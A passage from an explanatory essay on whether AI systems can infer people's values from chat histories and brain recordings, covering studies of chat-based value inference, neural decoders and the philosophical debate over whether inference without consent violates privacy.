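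| Benevolence (caring for people close to one) | 48% | 76% | 0.33 |
| Tradition | 19% | 54% | 0.15 |
| Power over resources | 22% | 49% | 0.11 |
| Security of society | 21% | 54% | 0.08 |
| Face (protecting one's public image) | 19% | 51% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction in thought | 38% | 75% | 0.01 |

Humility and achievement had the highest kappas. Self-direction in thought had the lowest, even though the model came within one point three times out of four. This is probably because most participants gave similar, high answers, so the model could come close to all of them without being able to tell participants apart. Their answers to the three items were also inconsistent with one another, which left little for a model to predict. The average kappa over all 19 values was 0.25. The model inferred both values in Mara's case, benevolence and achievement, relatively well.

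Yun and colleagues found that the model overstated how much participants valued autonomy and understated how much they valued tradition and power. They think the model probably acquired this tendency from its training data. The study would not have shown how large this bias can get, because its participants were between 20 and 29 years old, comfortable with technology, and recruited through personal and professional networks. An older, religious user who rarely mentions religion to a chatbot might get a much less accurate profile.

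When participants compared two unlabeled charts, one from their own survey answers and one from the model's, 75 percent thought their own represented them better. The five who preferred the model's chart had some good reasons. One realized she had misread some survey questions. Another thought that Korean respondents like her tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that the model's more decided answers suited her better. Survey answers are a sensible standard for comparison, but they can misrepresent a person's values.

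By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, and 17 worried about companies using the technology to build value profiles. Seventy percent did not feel uneasy about seeing their own conversations analyzed, so the concern was largely about who would do the analysis and why. The system also received information about people who had never consented, because one participant had talked about her mother's politics and another about his roommate's habits.

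### Silence and fluent explanations

One survey item measures how important it is to a person that their country is secure and stable. One participant, P6, answered 5 out of 6. The model predicted 2, with the explanation that he didn't really think about this. The subject had never come up in his chats with Day, and the model misinterpreted its absence as indifference.

A user's silence about a value is some evidence that they don't hold it, but how strong that evidence is depends on whether someone who held the value would have mentioned it. Suppose half of all users care about national stability, and that over a month of friendly chat, one in ten of those who care would bring it up, compared with one in fifty of those who don't. A month without any mention of it then lowers the probability that a user cares from 50 to 48 percent. Silence would be stronger evidence if someone talked about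 work every day for a month and never mentioned wanting to get ahead.

The survey format makes this error more likely because it requires an answer to all 57 items, even when the log contains no evidence for some of them. The error also affects other values. If a model marks 12 items as 2 when the person would have answered 5, the person's overall mean falls by 0.63, and the score of every value that did come up in conversation rises by the same amount relative to that mean. The profile then exaggerates the values the person happened to talk about. A system could avoid this by leaving an item blank when it has no evidence.

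The model could sometimes infer a value that a participant had never discussed. Another participant, P3, had also never talked about national security. The model combined his interest in a war strategy game, his reading on AI risk and his plans for law school, and gave the same answer he did, 5 out of 6. But it used thin evidence just as readily. For P1, it cited a cheap kebab he had enjoyed as a sign that he did not care about being wealthy, and answered 2 where he had answered 5. It gave P10 the maximum score for wanting to avoid being shamed, with 95 percent confidence, because she had described herself as embarrassed to exist. She had given herself a 3, explaining that she didn't much care what others thought of her.

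P6's reaction to his wrong score was perhaps more troubling than the score itself. After reading the model's explanation, he seemed to accept it: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The explanation was fluent but reflected a gap in the data, and it made him doubt a view he had stated himself. Yun and colleagues treat this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. Several other participants noticed the same risk.

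P6 may have learned something. He later conceded that the model sometimes captured his actual position better than his survey answers had. Another participant, P9, had rated caring for nature at 5, and the model gave her a 2. She thought the difference was fair, because she cares about nature but does little for it. The study cannot distinguish insight from mistaken agreement, because its only standard is what participants report about themselves. If a system's explanation changes that report, asking users to confirm an inference no longer provides an independent check on it, even when nobody intends to persuade them. Yun and colleagues suggest presenting the reasons for and against an inference, its uncertainty, and the messages it rests on. Another safeguard would be to ask users for their own answer before showing them the inference.

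### Interviews with consent

An interviewer can ask about subjects that never come up in casual chat. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults for a research interview of about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. It asked for their life stories, then about topics such as family, relationships and experiences of arrest, and followed up on their answers. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The researchers then gave a language model one person's transcript, told it to imitate that person, and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey that covers politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. They removed questions that overlapped substantively with the interview.

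In the best-known result, these simulations matched people's original survey answers 85 percent as often as the people themselves did when they repeated the survey two weeks later. Park and colleagues had participants repeat it because people don't answer a survey identically twice. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85 percent figure is therefore a ratio. Later papers sometimes leave out this comparison. The one by Matšenas and colleagues, for example, reports the figure simply as 85 percent accuracy.

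Park and colleagues have since revised the paper, using newer models, and the current version reports the raw percentages.

| Source of the answers | Matches with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from both | 72.8% |
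| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing the interview result by the two-week result gives about 87 percent, close to the original figure. But always choosing the most common answer would score 75 percent by the same calculation, without any information about the individual. The raw numbers are easier to interpret. A person's own consistency is about 20 percentage points higher than the score from always choosing the most common answer. The interview closes half of that gap, and adding the survey answers closes two-thirds.

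The interview did no better than a set of ordinary survey answers. Asking people about their values may take even less effort, because Yun and colleagues gave participants 20 minutes to complete the survey that the model tried to answer from a month of chats. A developer who infers values without asking therefore can't easily argue that they had no other way to get the information. The better argument is that people forget to update a survey and describe themselves as they would like to be, while a chat log keeps growing and records some of what they do.

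Participants also played economic games for real money, in which they chose, for example, how much to share with another player. Interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of these choices over demographics alone. The simulated people stayed closer than the real ones to whatever earned the most money. An agent acting on Mara's behalf may therefore misjudge how generous she is, even if it answers opinion questions much as she would.

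### Individuals and groups

Like the personality predictions from social media, these inferences can be profitable across many people and still unreliable for any one of them. Suppose a company has a score that correlates at 0.4 with how much people value achievement, and uses it to pick the top third of a million users. Assuming both are normally distributed, about half of the 333,000 people it picks will belong to the true top third, compared with a third if it picked at random. An advertiser would reach about 56,000 more of the people it wants, but a line in Mara's profile calling her highly ambitious would still have an even chance of being wrong. Cögendez and colleagues draw a similar distinction. According to Desmarais, they consider the risk to individuals quite small but see "major risks at large scale", such as manipulation campaigns.

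Average accuracy can also hide which people a system gets wrong. A system with little evidence about a person falls back on what is typical, so it tends to be wrong about people who are not typical, as Zaman and Garimella found with women and older users. A weak inference is most likely to misrepresent the people with the most unusual values, who also have the most to gain from an assistant that understands them. An inference of this quality about one person is a reasonable basis for a question. The assistant could ask Mara whether she would give up the course for the visits, but it should not decline a promotion interview on her behalf.

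Some attributes are easier to establish for an individual. Someone whose chat history is in Portuguese and mentions Brazilian prices almost certainly lives in Brazil, and several independent remarks about the same choice can make a value fairly certain too. The studies here report averages over many cases, some with strong evidence and some with weak. A system that could reliably tell these cases apart would be far more useful, and more intrusive, than one with the same average accuracy that could not.

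Predicting a group's opinions takes much less personal data than predicting an individual's. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a system small enough to run on a laptop predicted how different groups would answer opinion surveys, without interviews or training records of individuals. It got the direction of the differences between groups right 84.3 percent of the time, counting cases where it predicted no difference as half right. On average, about 6 percent of its simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. Park and colleagues found that simulations based on demographics made people within a group too similar and their opinions too predictable from their ideology. Still, a company could apply the European system's predictions to Mara based on the groups she belongs to, even if she had never written to a chatbot.

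## Inferring values from brain signals

Mara can choose what she types to a chatbot, but not how her brain responds when her father calls. In *Mental privacy*, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste argue that neural data are uniquely sensitive partly because they reflect subconscious and involuntary activity, including things people may not recognize in themselves. A recording might therefore reveal priorities Mara has never put into words. However, most decoders work on speech, images or passing states such as attention, and there is much less evidence about decoding lasting values.

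### What the devices measure

An EEG headset uses electrodes on the scalp to pick up the brain's electrical activity. It is cheap and portable, but the skull blurs the signal. An fMRI scanner tracks blood flow, which increases where neurons are more active. It divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and measures each one. But blood flow takes seconds to change, and the person has to lie still inside a room-sized machine.

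Implants record from inside the brain. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, used arrays of 64 tiny electrodes implanted in the motor cortex, which controls movement. To estimate how much nearby neurons were firing, their software counted how often the voltage at each electrode crossed a threshold in each step of 10 or 20 milliseconds. Implants give the clearest signal, but they require surgery and cover only a few small patches of the brain.

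What a decoder is built to detect matters as much as the device. Intended speech is what someone is trying to say at that moment. A passing state, such as attention or fear, may last for seconds or minutes, while a value lasts for years and affects choices in many situations. An implant that decodes Mara's speech very well might give a system no information about whether she puts family above career, unless she talks about it.

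### How a decoder works

To train a decoder, researchers record a person's brain activity while they know what the person is hearing, seeing or trying to do. They fit a model that links the recordings to those events, then test it on recordings they did not use for training.

Many decoders rely on a model that works in the opposite direction and predicts how the brain will respond to a given sentence or picture. To decode a new recording, the system tries out candidates and keeps the one whose predicted response is closest to the measured one. In its simplest form, which *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) sets out for images, this means choosing the candidate with the smallest value of:

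sum over voxels of (predicted response − measured response)²

Suppose Mara hears a sentence in the scanner, and two voxels respond at 0.7 and 0.3. The model predicts 0.8 and 0.1 for "she missed her train", which gives a total squared error of 0.05. It predicts 0.2 and 0.6 for "he baked some bread", which gives an error of 0.34. The decoder therefore outputs the sentence about the train.

For language, the candidates usually come from a language model. In The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*, the neural privacy scholar Nita Farahany gives the example of "close the", which is most likely followed by "door" or "window". A system that has decoded the first words can guess the rest. This makes decoders much better, but part of their output then reflects how people usually talk. A language model's conclusions from a sick note had the same weakness.

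### The fMRI language decoder

In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that turns fMRI recordings into continuous text. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, and the researchers built a separate decoder for each person. When one participant later heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People’s Minds* (2023) reports that the output closely matched the meaning of the original words about half the time.

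The decoders had some success even when participants heard no speech. Participants imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify which one from the decoders' output. When participants watched silent films, the output described some of the events.

The researchers also tested whether the method would work on someone who didn't cooperate. A decoder trained on one person produced unintelligible text for another. Participants could also defeat their own decoder while a story was playing by naming and imagining animals or by telling themselves a different story.

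Even when it works, this kind of decoding reveals little about the participant's values. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* describes an example from a later version, in which the participant heard a waitress at an ice cream parlor say that she didn't know where she wanted to be. The decoder produced a sentence about a boring job that involved taking orders. It picked up some of the waitress's dissatisfaction, but the participant might have thought she was lucky to have the job.

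### Cooperation since 2023

The 2023 decoder needed the person's cooperation both during hours of training and during use. Later work has greatly reduced the training requirement. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) recorded three people and decoded each person's brain activity using decoders trained on the other two. With only 70 minutes of recordings of that person watching silent films, a converter learned to translate their brain activity into the activity the other two would have shown.

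The converted decoder scored 8.3 standard deviations above chance, compared with 15.3 for a decoder trained on 10 hours of the person's own data. These scores measure how clearly the output beat chance, so their ratio doesn't show how much less meaning the converted decoder recovered. Tang and Huth noted that the converted decoder's output was less precise and less consistent.

Their result also complicates consent, because someone might agree to watch films in a scanner without realizing that the recordings could help decode language from their brain. Tang and Huth raise this concern and call for new rights and regulations to protect mental privacy. However, Airhart (2025), in *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*, reports that the results were still unusable if participants resisted by thinking other thoughts.

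Decoders for viewed images need even less from a new person. The system in *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* used 200 images and the person's responses to them, with no retraining. It picked the image the person was looking at from about 900 candidates 22.7 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for a random guess, and ranked it in the top five 54.0 percent of the time. *ZEBRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) needed no earlier recordings of the new person and matched fully trained models on several measures, but *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) still describes decoding without such recordings as largely unsolved.

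Decoding has also become faster. *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026) reports reliable decoding within about 10 seconds of a person viewing an image, as early as their second visit. All these systems still need someone to lie in a scanner and look at the pictures, so an unwilling person could close their eyes.

Portable devices would remove the need for a scanner, but their signals are harder to decode. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) tested a decoder on 723 people who read or listened to a total of five million words. It did worse with EEG than with MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, and worse with listening than with reading, though it kept improving with more data. *Brain-CLIPLM* argues that EEG is better suited to recovering compressed meaning than complete sentences.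 Knowing the rough topic of a person's thoughts might be enough for an advertiser, but it would rarely indicate which of two values the person would give up for the other.

### Inner speech

Kunz and colleagues studied four people with severe speech impairments from ALS or a stroke. The participants had implants as part of a clinical trial of devices that turn attempted speech into text. Attempting to speak is tiring for people with paralysis, so the researchers tested whether imagining the words was enough.

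Three participants used a real-time decoder while silently saying sentences they had been shown. The decoder got between 14 and 33 percent of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and between 26 and 54 percent wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two participants tried. Inner speech produced much the same pattern of activity as attempted speech, but weaker, so a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also decode inner speech at better than chance.

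The researchers then looked for inner speech that they hadn't asked participants to produce. One participant memorized a sequence of three arrows before copying it with a joystick, and a decoder could partly identify the arrows from a speech area of her brain. It couldn't do this when she had to remember a single arrow or a line drawing, which suggests that she was silently repeating words such as "up, right, up". Two others counted colored shapes on a screen, and the number words that the decoder produced tended to rise as they counted.

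Free thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about prompts such as a favorite movie quote, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds. Most of the output was gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish the sentences because they couldn't tell whether the words represented what the participants were thinking.

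The researchers tested two safeguards. The first is for devices that decode attempted speech. During training, the researchers labeled recordings of inner speech as silence, so the decoder learned to ignore inner speech. This worked well on stored recordings, but they had not yet tried it in real time. The second is for devices that decode inner speech, and it keeps the decoder locked until the user silently says a keyword. In real-time tests with one participant, the system correctly detected whether she had said the keyword 98.75 percent of the time, and the lower bound of the confidence interval was 93 percent.

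Both safeguards control what the device outputs, but the recordings still contain traces of inner speech, so anyone who obtained them could train another decoder without the safeguards. Even if decoders eventually transcribe private thoughts accurately, a system would still have to infer Mara's values from the resulting text, with many of the same problems it has with her chat messages. The text would include things she had decided not to say, but also passing impulses and ideas she had considered and rejected.

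### Attention, emotions and reactions

Szoszkiewicz and Yuste report that consumer EEG headsets can detect attention, relaxation and basic emotions such as fear or disgust, with accuracy that varies considerably between people. The headsets don't transcribe thoughts. If a system detects that a user is anxious at 3 p.m., it can infer little about her values unless it also identifies what she is anxious about.

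A system can find out more about a person by showing them something and measuring their brain's response. Farahany cites reports that workers in China had to wear EEG headsets while being shown communist messages, and warns that a state could use their reactions as evidence against them. *Privacy-Preserving Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) describes an experiment in which people watched politicians, rated their dominance and trustworthiness, and voted for them. The participants' EEG signals differed between politicians, and the review concludes that political preferences "can be inferred" from such signals.

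A reaction can have several causes. If Mara tenses up at a photo of her manager, she may dislike him, or she may have just remembered an unfinished report. More measurements of the same reaction won't show which explanation is right, just as repeated purchases of fair-trade coffee that also tastes better won't show whether the buyer cares about fair trade or taste.

### Political ideology

Political ideology is closer to a value than a passing reaction is, and researchers have tried to predict it for individuals from brain scans. In *Functional connectivity signatures of political ideology* (2022), Yang, Wilson and colleagues scanned 174 young adults in Ohio for 90 minutes each while they rested and did eight tasks unrelated to politics. For each task, they calculated how strongly activity in each of 268 brain regions correlated with activity in the others. A neural network used these correlations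 to predict how liberal or conservative each person had said they were.

The table shows how well different kinds of information separated liberals from conservatives. AUC, the measure that the study of Facebook Likes used, is the probability that a model can tell which person is which when given one liberal and one conservative. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Brain activity in one task (the four best tasks) | 0.625 to 0.674 |
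| How conservative the person's mother and father are | 0.726 |
| Brain activity in all tasks plus all survey answers | 0.835 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that the difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant, but two survey answers about someone's parents still did at least as well as any single scanning task. The score of 0.835 doesn't show how much the scans contributed, because that model also used other survey answers, such as income and education. Facebook Likes alone had scored 0.85 at telling Democrats from Republicans, although in a different population. The scans were used to predict the answer to a single question, which each participant had been willing to answer.

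Some earlier results look far stronger. *Nonpolitical Images Evoke Neural Predictors of Political Ideology* predicted ideology from people's brain responses to disgusting pictures, and Yang and colleagues cite its AUCs as 0.981 with many images and 0.845 with one. The prediction failed for the other kinds of pictures the researchers tried.

A replication in related research is a reason to be careful with such numbers. *Political Orientations Are Correlated with Brain Structure in Young Adults* found that conservative students tended to have more gray matter in the right amygdala, a region involved in processing fear, with a correlation of 0.23 in a sample of 90. Petropoulos Petalas, Schumacher and Scholte (2024), in *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?*, repeated the test with 928 people in the Netherlands and found a correlation of 0.068, which accounts for less than half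 a percent of the variation between people. They couldn't reproduce the original study's other main finding, about the anterior cingulate cortex.

The replication concerned the brain's structure, so it doesn't refute predictions based on brain activity, but it does show how much a striking result can shrink in a larger sample. It also shows why ideology is a poor substitute for values. The amount of gray matter in the amygdala was linked to how conservative people said they were on social issues, but not on economic ones. Voters for the Dutch Socialist Party, which is left-wing on economics and whose voters are conservative on social issues, had more of it on average than voters for other left-wing parties. A single score from liberal to conservative would hide that combination of values.

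### Values and moral judgments

A few studies have looked at values more directly. Chuang, Su and Goh (2020), in *Neural responses reveal associations between personal values and value-based decisions*, compared fMRI responses during decisions with answers to a survey based on Schwartz's theory. *The neural correlates of value hierarchies* sorted 610 Chinese students into three groups by their questionnaire answers, including one that prioritized tradition and the welfare of others and one that prioritized openness to change. The groups differed on average in the activity and connections of the insula, a region deep in the brain. This average difference isn't enough to tell what an individual student values from a scan.

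*Default egocentrism* (Welborn, Dieffenbach and Lieberman, 2023) came closer to reading an individual attitude. While participants judged political and social issues, a classifier used their brain activity to predict whether they supported each position. But the classifier also worked when participants judged someone else's attitude, and the brain patterns for their own support and another person's partly overlapped. A decoder that detects "support" in a woman's brain activity might therefore be picking up her judgment of her father's opinion instead of her own.

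Most research on moral judgment is about which brain regions are more active when people think about morality. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* lists experiments with between 8 and 40 people that compare brain activity during moral judgments with activity during other judgments, such as those about beauty. These comparisons don't predict which side of a dilemma a particular person will take, so they provide no accuracy figure to compare with a questionnaire's.

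None of these studies has scanned a new person and correctly ranked their values. A decoder that could do this would also be hard to train. Researchers know exactly which words they played to a participant, but they have no such record of what the participant values, so they would have to use questionnaire answers or behavior instead. A decoder trained on questionnaires would learn to predict questionnaire answers, which Mara could give in 20 minutes without a scanner.

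Brain data might still reveal a reaction that is missing from text because someone is hiding it or hasn't noticed it. Such data could also help people who can't speak or type to express what they want. For inferring values, though, these advantages over text remain mostly hypothetical.

### Brain responses as feedback

Brain signals can also be used to correct an AI system as it acts. When people notice a mistake, their EEG shows a characteristic response, called an error-related potential, within a fraction of a second. In laboratory experiments, researchers have used this signal to tell a robot that it has picked the wrong one of two options. A learning system can treat the signal as a negative reward, without the person having to press a button or explain anything.

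A single signal is weak evidence. Suppose a detector responds to 80 percent of an assistant's mistakes but also, wrongly, to 20 percent of its correct actions. If 10 of every 100 actions are mistakes, the detector responds to 8 mistakes and 18 correct actions, so an action that triggers it has only a 31 percent chance of being a mistake. If the assistant repeats the action and the detector independently responds again, the probability rises to 64 percent. Repetition is harmless when a robot is sorting objects, but an assistant that has declined Mara's promotion interview can't decline it again to check whether she objects.

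A developer also can't tell from the signal why Mara reacted. The assistant might have gone against her values, misspelled her father's name, or done something sensible that she hadn't expected. Using her reactions as rewards could therefore train the assistant to avoid surprising her.

*Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* proposes using brain signals that are more closely related to values. It set out to test whether a brain-computer interface could detect that a word is morally charged for someone, and whether they agree or disagree with a moral statement. The topics were immigration, racism, gender equality and LGBTQ rights. A chatbot with this ability could respond to a user's moral reactions without the user describing them. But the researchers first used four questionnaires to select participants with egalitarian attitudes, so they already knew roughly which statements the participants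 would agree with. The design tests whether a device can detect reactions in people whose values are known, and inferring a stranger's values from such reactions would be a further step.

### Is a thought only in the brain?

Some philosophers doubt that even a perfect brain recording could settle what someone is thinking. According to externalism, the content of a thought depends partly on things outside the head. Rainey uses this view in *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content* to argue that decoders don't read minds.

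One of his examples comes from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Donald believes he has gout but not arthritis. In our world he is wrong, because gout is a kind of arthritis. In a world where people used the word "arthritis" only for other joint diseases, he would be right. His brain is identical in both cases, so the difference in what he believes must come from how the people around him use the word. Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about natural substances. On a "Twin Earth" where the metal called "gold" has a different chemical structure, people who think about "gold" are thinking about a different metal than we are.

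Andy Clark and David Chalmers go further and argue that objects can be part of thinking itself. If someone relies on a notebook as others rely on memory, the notebook is part of the system that remembers, and a brain scan would miss it.

Rainey aims to raise doubt about the phrase "mind reading" without claiming to prove externalism. He prefers "mental state prediction", because decoders predict mental states from correlations in data. In his view, the main danger is that people will trust these predictions over what a person says about their own mind, and reduce the person to a stream of data. He concludes that regulating the data is a better response than creating new rights against mind reading.

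The first part of this argument has a good reply. Besides brain signals, a decoder always relies on training data and a language model, which come from the same world as the person in the scanner and supply much of the context that externalists say is missing. If it correctly predicts that Donald is worrying about his joints, he has lost some privacy, whichever theory of meaning is true, and calling the result a prediction doesn't make it less intrusive.

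The objection is stronger for values. Two people could respond the same way to the word "family" even if one means her parents and the other means the friends she lives with, and only their histories would show the difference. Putting family above career is also a pattern in what someone gives up over months or years, not just a reaction to a word. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the budget Mara uses to set aside money for train tickets may even be part of how she holds that value, and the assistant already has a copy of the budget.

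## Whether an inference made without consent wrongs a person

Suppose the line "puts family above career" is true of Mara, nobody at the company has read it, and the assistant has not yet acted on it. She comes across it in her settings and feels wronged. One argument that she is right goes as follows:

1. People have a claim to decide who knows what they value.
2. An accurate inference gives someone that knowledge as surely as stealing a diary would.
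3. Making the inference without consent therefore infringes the claim, even if nothing follows from it.

A claim in this sense is a moral right that puts duties on others. In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson (2018) distinguish infringing a right, or acting against it, from violating it, or acting against it without good enough reason. A detective may infringe a suspect's right to privacy without violating it. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether the company had a justification. Someone who rejects the argument can still object if the company later uses the line to manipulate her.

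### Whether people have a claim over their values

In her 1975 essay *The Right to Privacy*, Judith Jarvis Thomson denied that anyone has a right that a fact about them remain unknown. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, quotes her as saying that someone can violate a man's privacy by looking at him or listening to him, but not "by simply knowing something about him". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that other rights, mainly those over property and the body, already cover whatever a right to privacy would protect. On this view, a thief who reads Mara's diary wrongs her by using something that belongs to her. Pomona College's *Thomson on privacy* adds that she thought people may even gossip about personal facts, provided they learned them without violating a right and break no confidence.

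Most people would find this too permissive. Rumbold and Wilson instead use the philosopher Andrei Marmor's account, in which the right to privacy protects a person's interest in having a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves to different people. Mara may want her father to see how much the visits matter and her manager to see how much the job does. The control is only "reasonable" because people can't fully determine how others see them and shouldn't have too much power to do so.

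A claim to decide who knows things about you would also cover too much. Menges (2024), in *The right to privacy and the deep self*, imagines that you email distant friends to tell them you have fallen in love, and your housemate secretly scrambles the message so that they can't read it. The housemate has taken away your choice about who knows, but has learned nothing. Menges thinks this wrongs you in some way other than violating your privacy. The claim is more plausibly a right against others learning certain things than a right to decide who learns them.

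Values are harder to classify as private than medical facts are. Rumbold and Wilson hold that whether someone is wise, modest or morally upstanding is a judgment other people are entitled to make, not private information. "Puts family above career" lies between a medical fact and a judgment of that kind. Calling Mara a devoted daughter is clearly a judgment of her, but she can keep an aim to herself, and an observer can be mistaken about it. A person's claim over their aims therefore seems defensible, although it can't extend to everything others think of them.

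### The comparison with a diary

Comparing inference to stealing a diary may make inference look worse than it is, since the theft is part of what makes stealing a diary wrong. But someone who reads a diary without stealing it still learns things. Munch, in *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, describes an "epistemic" account on which this learning diminishes the owner's privacy. If learning is what diminishes privacy, it shouldn't matter much whether someone reads a fact or infers it.

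Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, extends the point to statistical reasoning of the form "most Fs are Gs, this person is an F, so this person is probably a G". Perhaps most people who give up a course for train tickets care more about family than career, and Mara gave one up, so she probably does too. The result is a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, which may fall short of outright belief. Munch argues that the main explanations of why privacy violations are wrong also apply to some of these inferences, and he calls the privacy at stake "credal privacy". One explanation is that others may misuse what they find out. A manager who is 95 percent sure that Mara will put her father before a deadline can pass her over as easily as one who is certain.

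How much privacy Mara loses depends on the evidence for the conclusion as well as on whether it is true. Someone who guesses right by flipping a coin has learned nothing about her. Five coffee purchases left the system far from certain that she cares about labor conditions, and it could infer almost nothing from a month of silence about national security. The phrase "as surely as stealing a diary" therefore overstates how well current systems can infer values. The argument doesn't need the phrase, because well-founded confidence is enough to threaten her interest in how she presents herself.

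Whether anyone has learned anything about Mara is a harder question if nobody has read the line inferred about her values. On access theories of privacy, the unread line is like the diary that the stranger in the coffee shop kept shut. On control theories, she may lose privacy as soon as the line exists. Thomson objected to such theories with the case of a neighbor who invents a device that can see through walls. Mara can no longer control who sees her at home, but the neighbor doesn't seem to infringe her right to privacy until the device is on. A company that could infer her values but doesn't is like the neighbor with the device off, while one that has stored the line is like a neighbor who has used the device to make a recording that nobody has watched.

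Menges's account requires information to "flow", meaning that it goes from unknown to known, so the answer depends on whether software can know anything. But it would be odd if the answer depended entirely on whether a human had read the line. Once the assistant starts leaving evening courses out of its suggestions, the line affects Mara's life much as it would if a person had read it. Until then, the access theorist has a good case that she faces a risk but has not yet suffered a loss.

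### Information that Mara gave freely

Unlike a diary owner, Mara sent the messages herself. In Thomson's example, someone absentmindedly leaves a private picture where a visitor would have trouble avoiding it. Thomson concludes that the owner has waived the right that others not look at it. Rumbold and Wilson think the same reasoning would cover anything the visitor could infer from the picture. They reject that reasoning because a person has to waive a right on purpose, and someone who leaves the keys in a car, for example, still owns the car.

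Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress who posts her genetic code online to promote medical research. She doesn't realize that it reveals a rare disorder she wants to keep secret. Brian, a researcher, identifies the disorder from the code and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson argue that Annabel gave up her privacy over the code but not over the disorder, because she never intended to reveal it. More surprisingly, they also accept that if Sherlock Holmes met her at a party and set about deducing the disorder from her stories, he would infringe her right to privacy even if he told no one.

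The duty covers only information that someone has reason to think was private and that the person it concerns would want to keep private. Rumbold and Wilson apply this to Samaritans Radar, an app that a suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014. It scanned the public tweets of people a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress, without telling the people who wrote the tweets. The charity argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but it withdrew the app within nine days. Rumbold and Wilson would allow a similar analysis that looks for flu, since people who tweet about a cough rarely mind others knowing they have one.

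By this test, the line about Mara may be harmless, because plenty of people say openly that family comes first. A line saying that she is losing her faith is less likely to be. But what people want to keep private also varies. Rumbold and Wilson give the example of an Orthodox Jewish woman for whom a photograph of her with her hair down is deeply private, although a neighbor in an English village might not guess it. They recommend considering whether someone may belong to a minority with different norms, and whether their other actions indicate what they want. An assistant following this advice would have to infer some things about Mara to decide which other inferences to avoid.

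### The Inference Principle

Mainz defends the opposite view, that anyone who obtains information legitimately can infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. He calls this the Inference Principle. In his first example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith doesn't know that this means his kidneys are failing, and wouldn't want Tom to know. Tom infers that they are, and it is hard to see what he has done wrong.

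His second example is closer to an AI system. Jones often talks to his neighbor Tim, a data scientist, about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data and discovers that owners of that type of truck usually vote Republican. He then uses the model to infer Jones's politics, which Jones has always kept from him, and the inference is correct. Mainz thinks Tim hasn't violated Jones's privacy either.

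The principle resembles Robert Nozick's theory of property, under which a distribution is just if it arose from a just distribution through just steps. Mainz asks where the wrong could have occurred if Tim obtained every piece of information properly. A critic will answer that the inference itself was the wrong, and the principle can't be used to refute this because it assumes that inference is innocent. Mainz separately argues that merely having a thought doesn't violate anyone's rights. For readers who doubt this, he points out that Tim's computer did the reasoning.

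That last point may help his critics more than him. Tom could hardly avoid drawing his conclusion about the kidneys, and people have strong reasons to resist any duty that governs their thoughts. Neither reason applies to a company that runs a program over a month of messages, because the company can choose not to run it and freedom of thought belongs to people.

Mainz's best objection to Rumbold and Wilson has the same weakness. Suppose Tim knows that truck ownership correlates with voting, and knows he won't be able to stop himself from inferring how Jones votes. Their view seems to require him to look away when Jones drives home and to cover his ears when Jones wants to talk about the truck. That is an absurd demand to make of a neighbor, but a software company can meet the equivalent duty by not asking its model certain questions.

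Mainz also questions the claim that people can waive rights only on purpose. If consent is an act of communication, someone can communicate it without meaning to, and he notes that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share. This point is fair for advertising on social networks but less convincing for a sick note, since people can know that inferences happen without being able to guess which ones.

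His principle may permit less than it appears to, because it applies only to information that someone obtained legitimately, and he doesn't settle what counts as legitimate. He suggests that if Tom had asked Smith about dialysis in order to deduce something Smith wanted hidden, Tom might have obtained the answers by deception. A chatbot with hidden instructions to draw out a user's personality would raise the same problem. An example from Rumbold and Wilson could widen the exception further. If you give a neighbor a key to your garden so that he can water the flowers, he may not use it to swim in your pool. If Mara's messages came with a similar limit, the company could violate it by inferring her values from them. Whether information can carry such limits probably matters more for AI systems than whether inference is innocent in itself.

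### Friends and shopkeepers

People routinely infer each other's values and secrets. Rumbold and Wilson themselves give the examples of noticing a colleague's new clothes and realizing they are seeing someone, or gathering from remarks at a family meal that your sister has lost her job. Mainz argues that if Facebook violates someone's privacy by inferring their politics from their friends' politics, then so does anyone who makes the same guess about an acquaintance.

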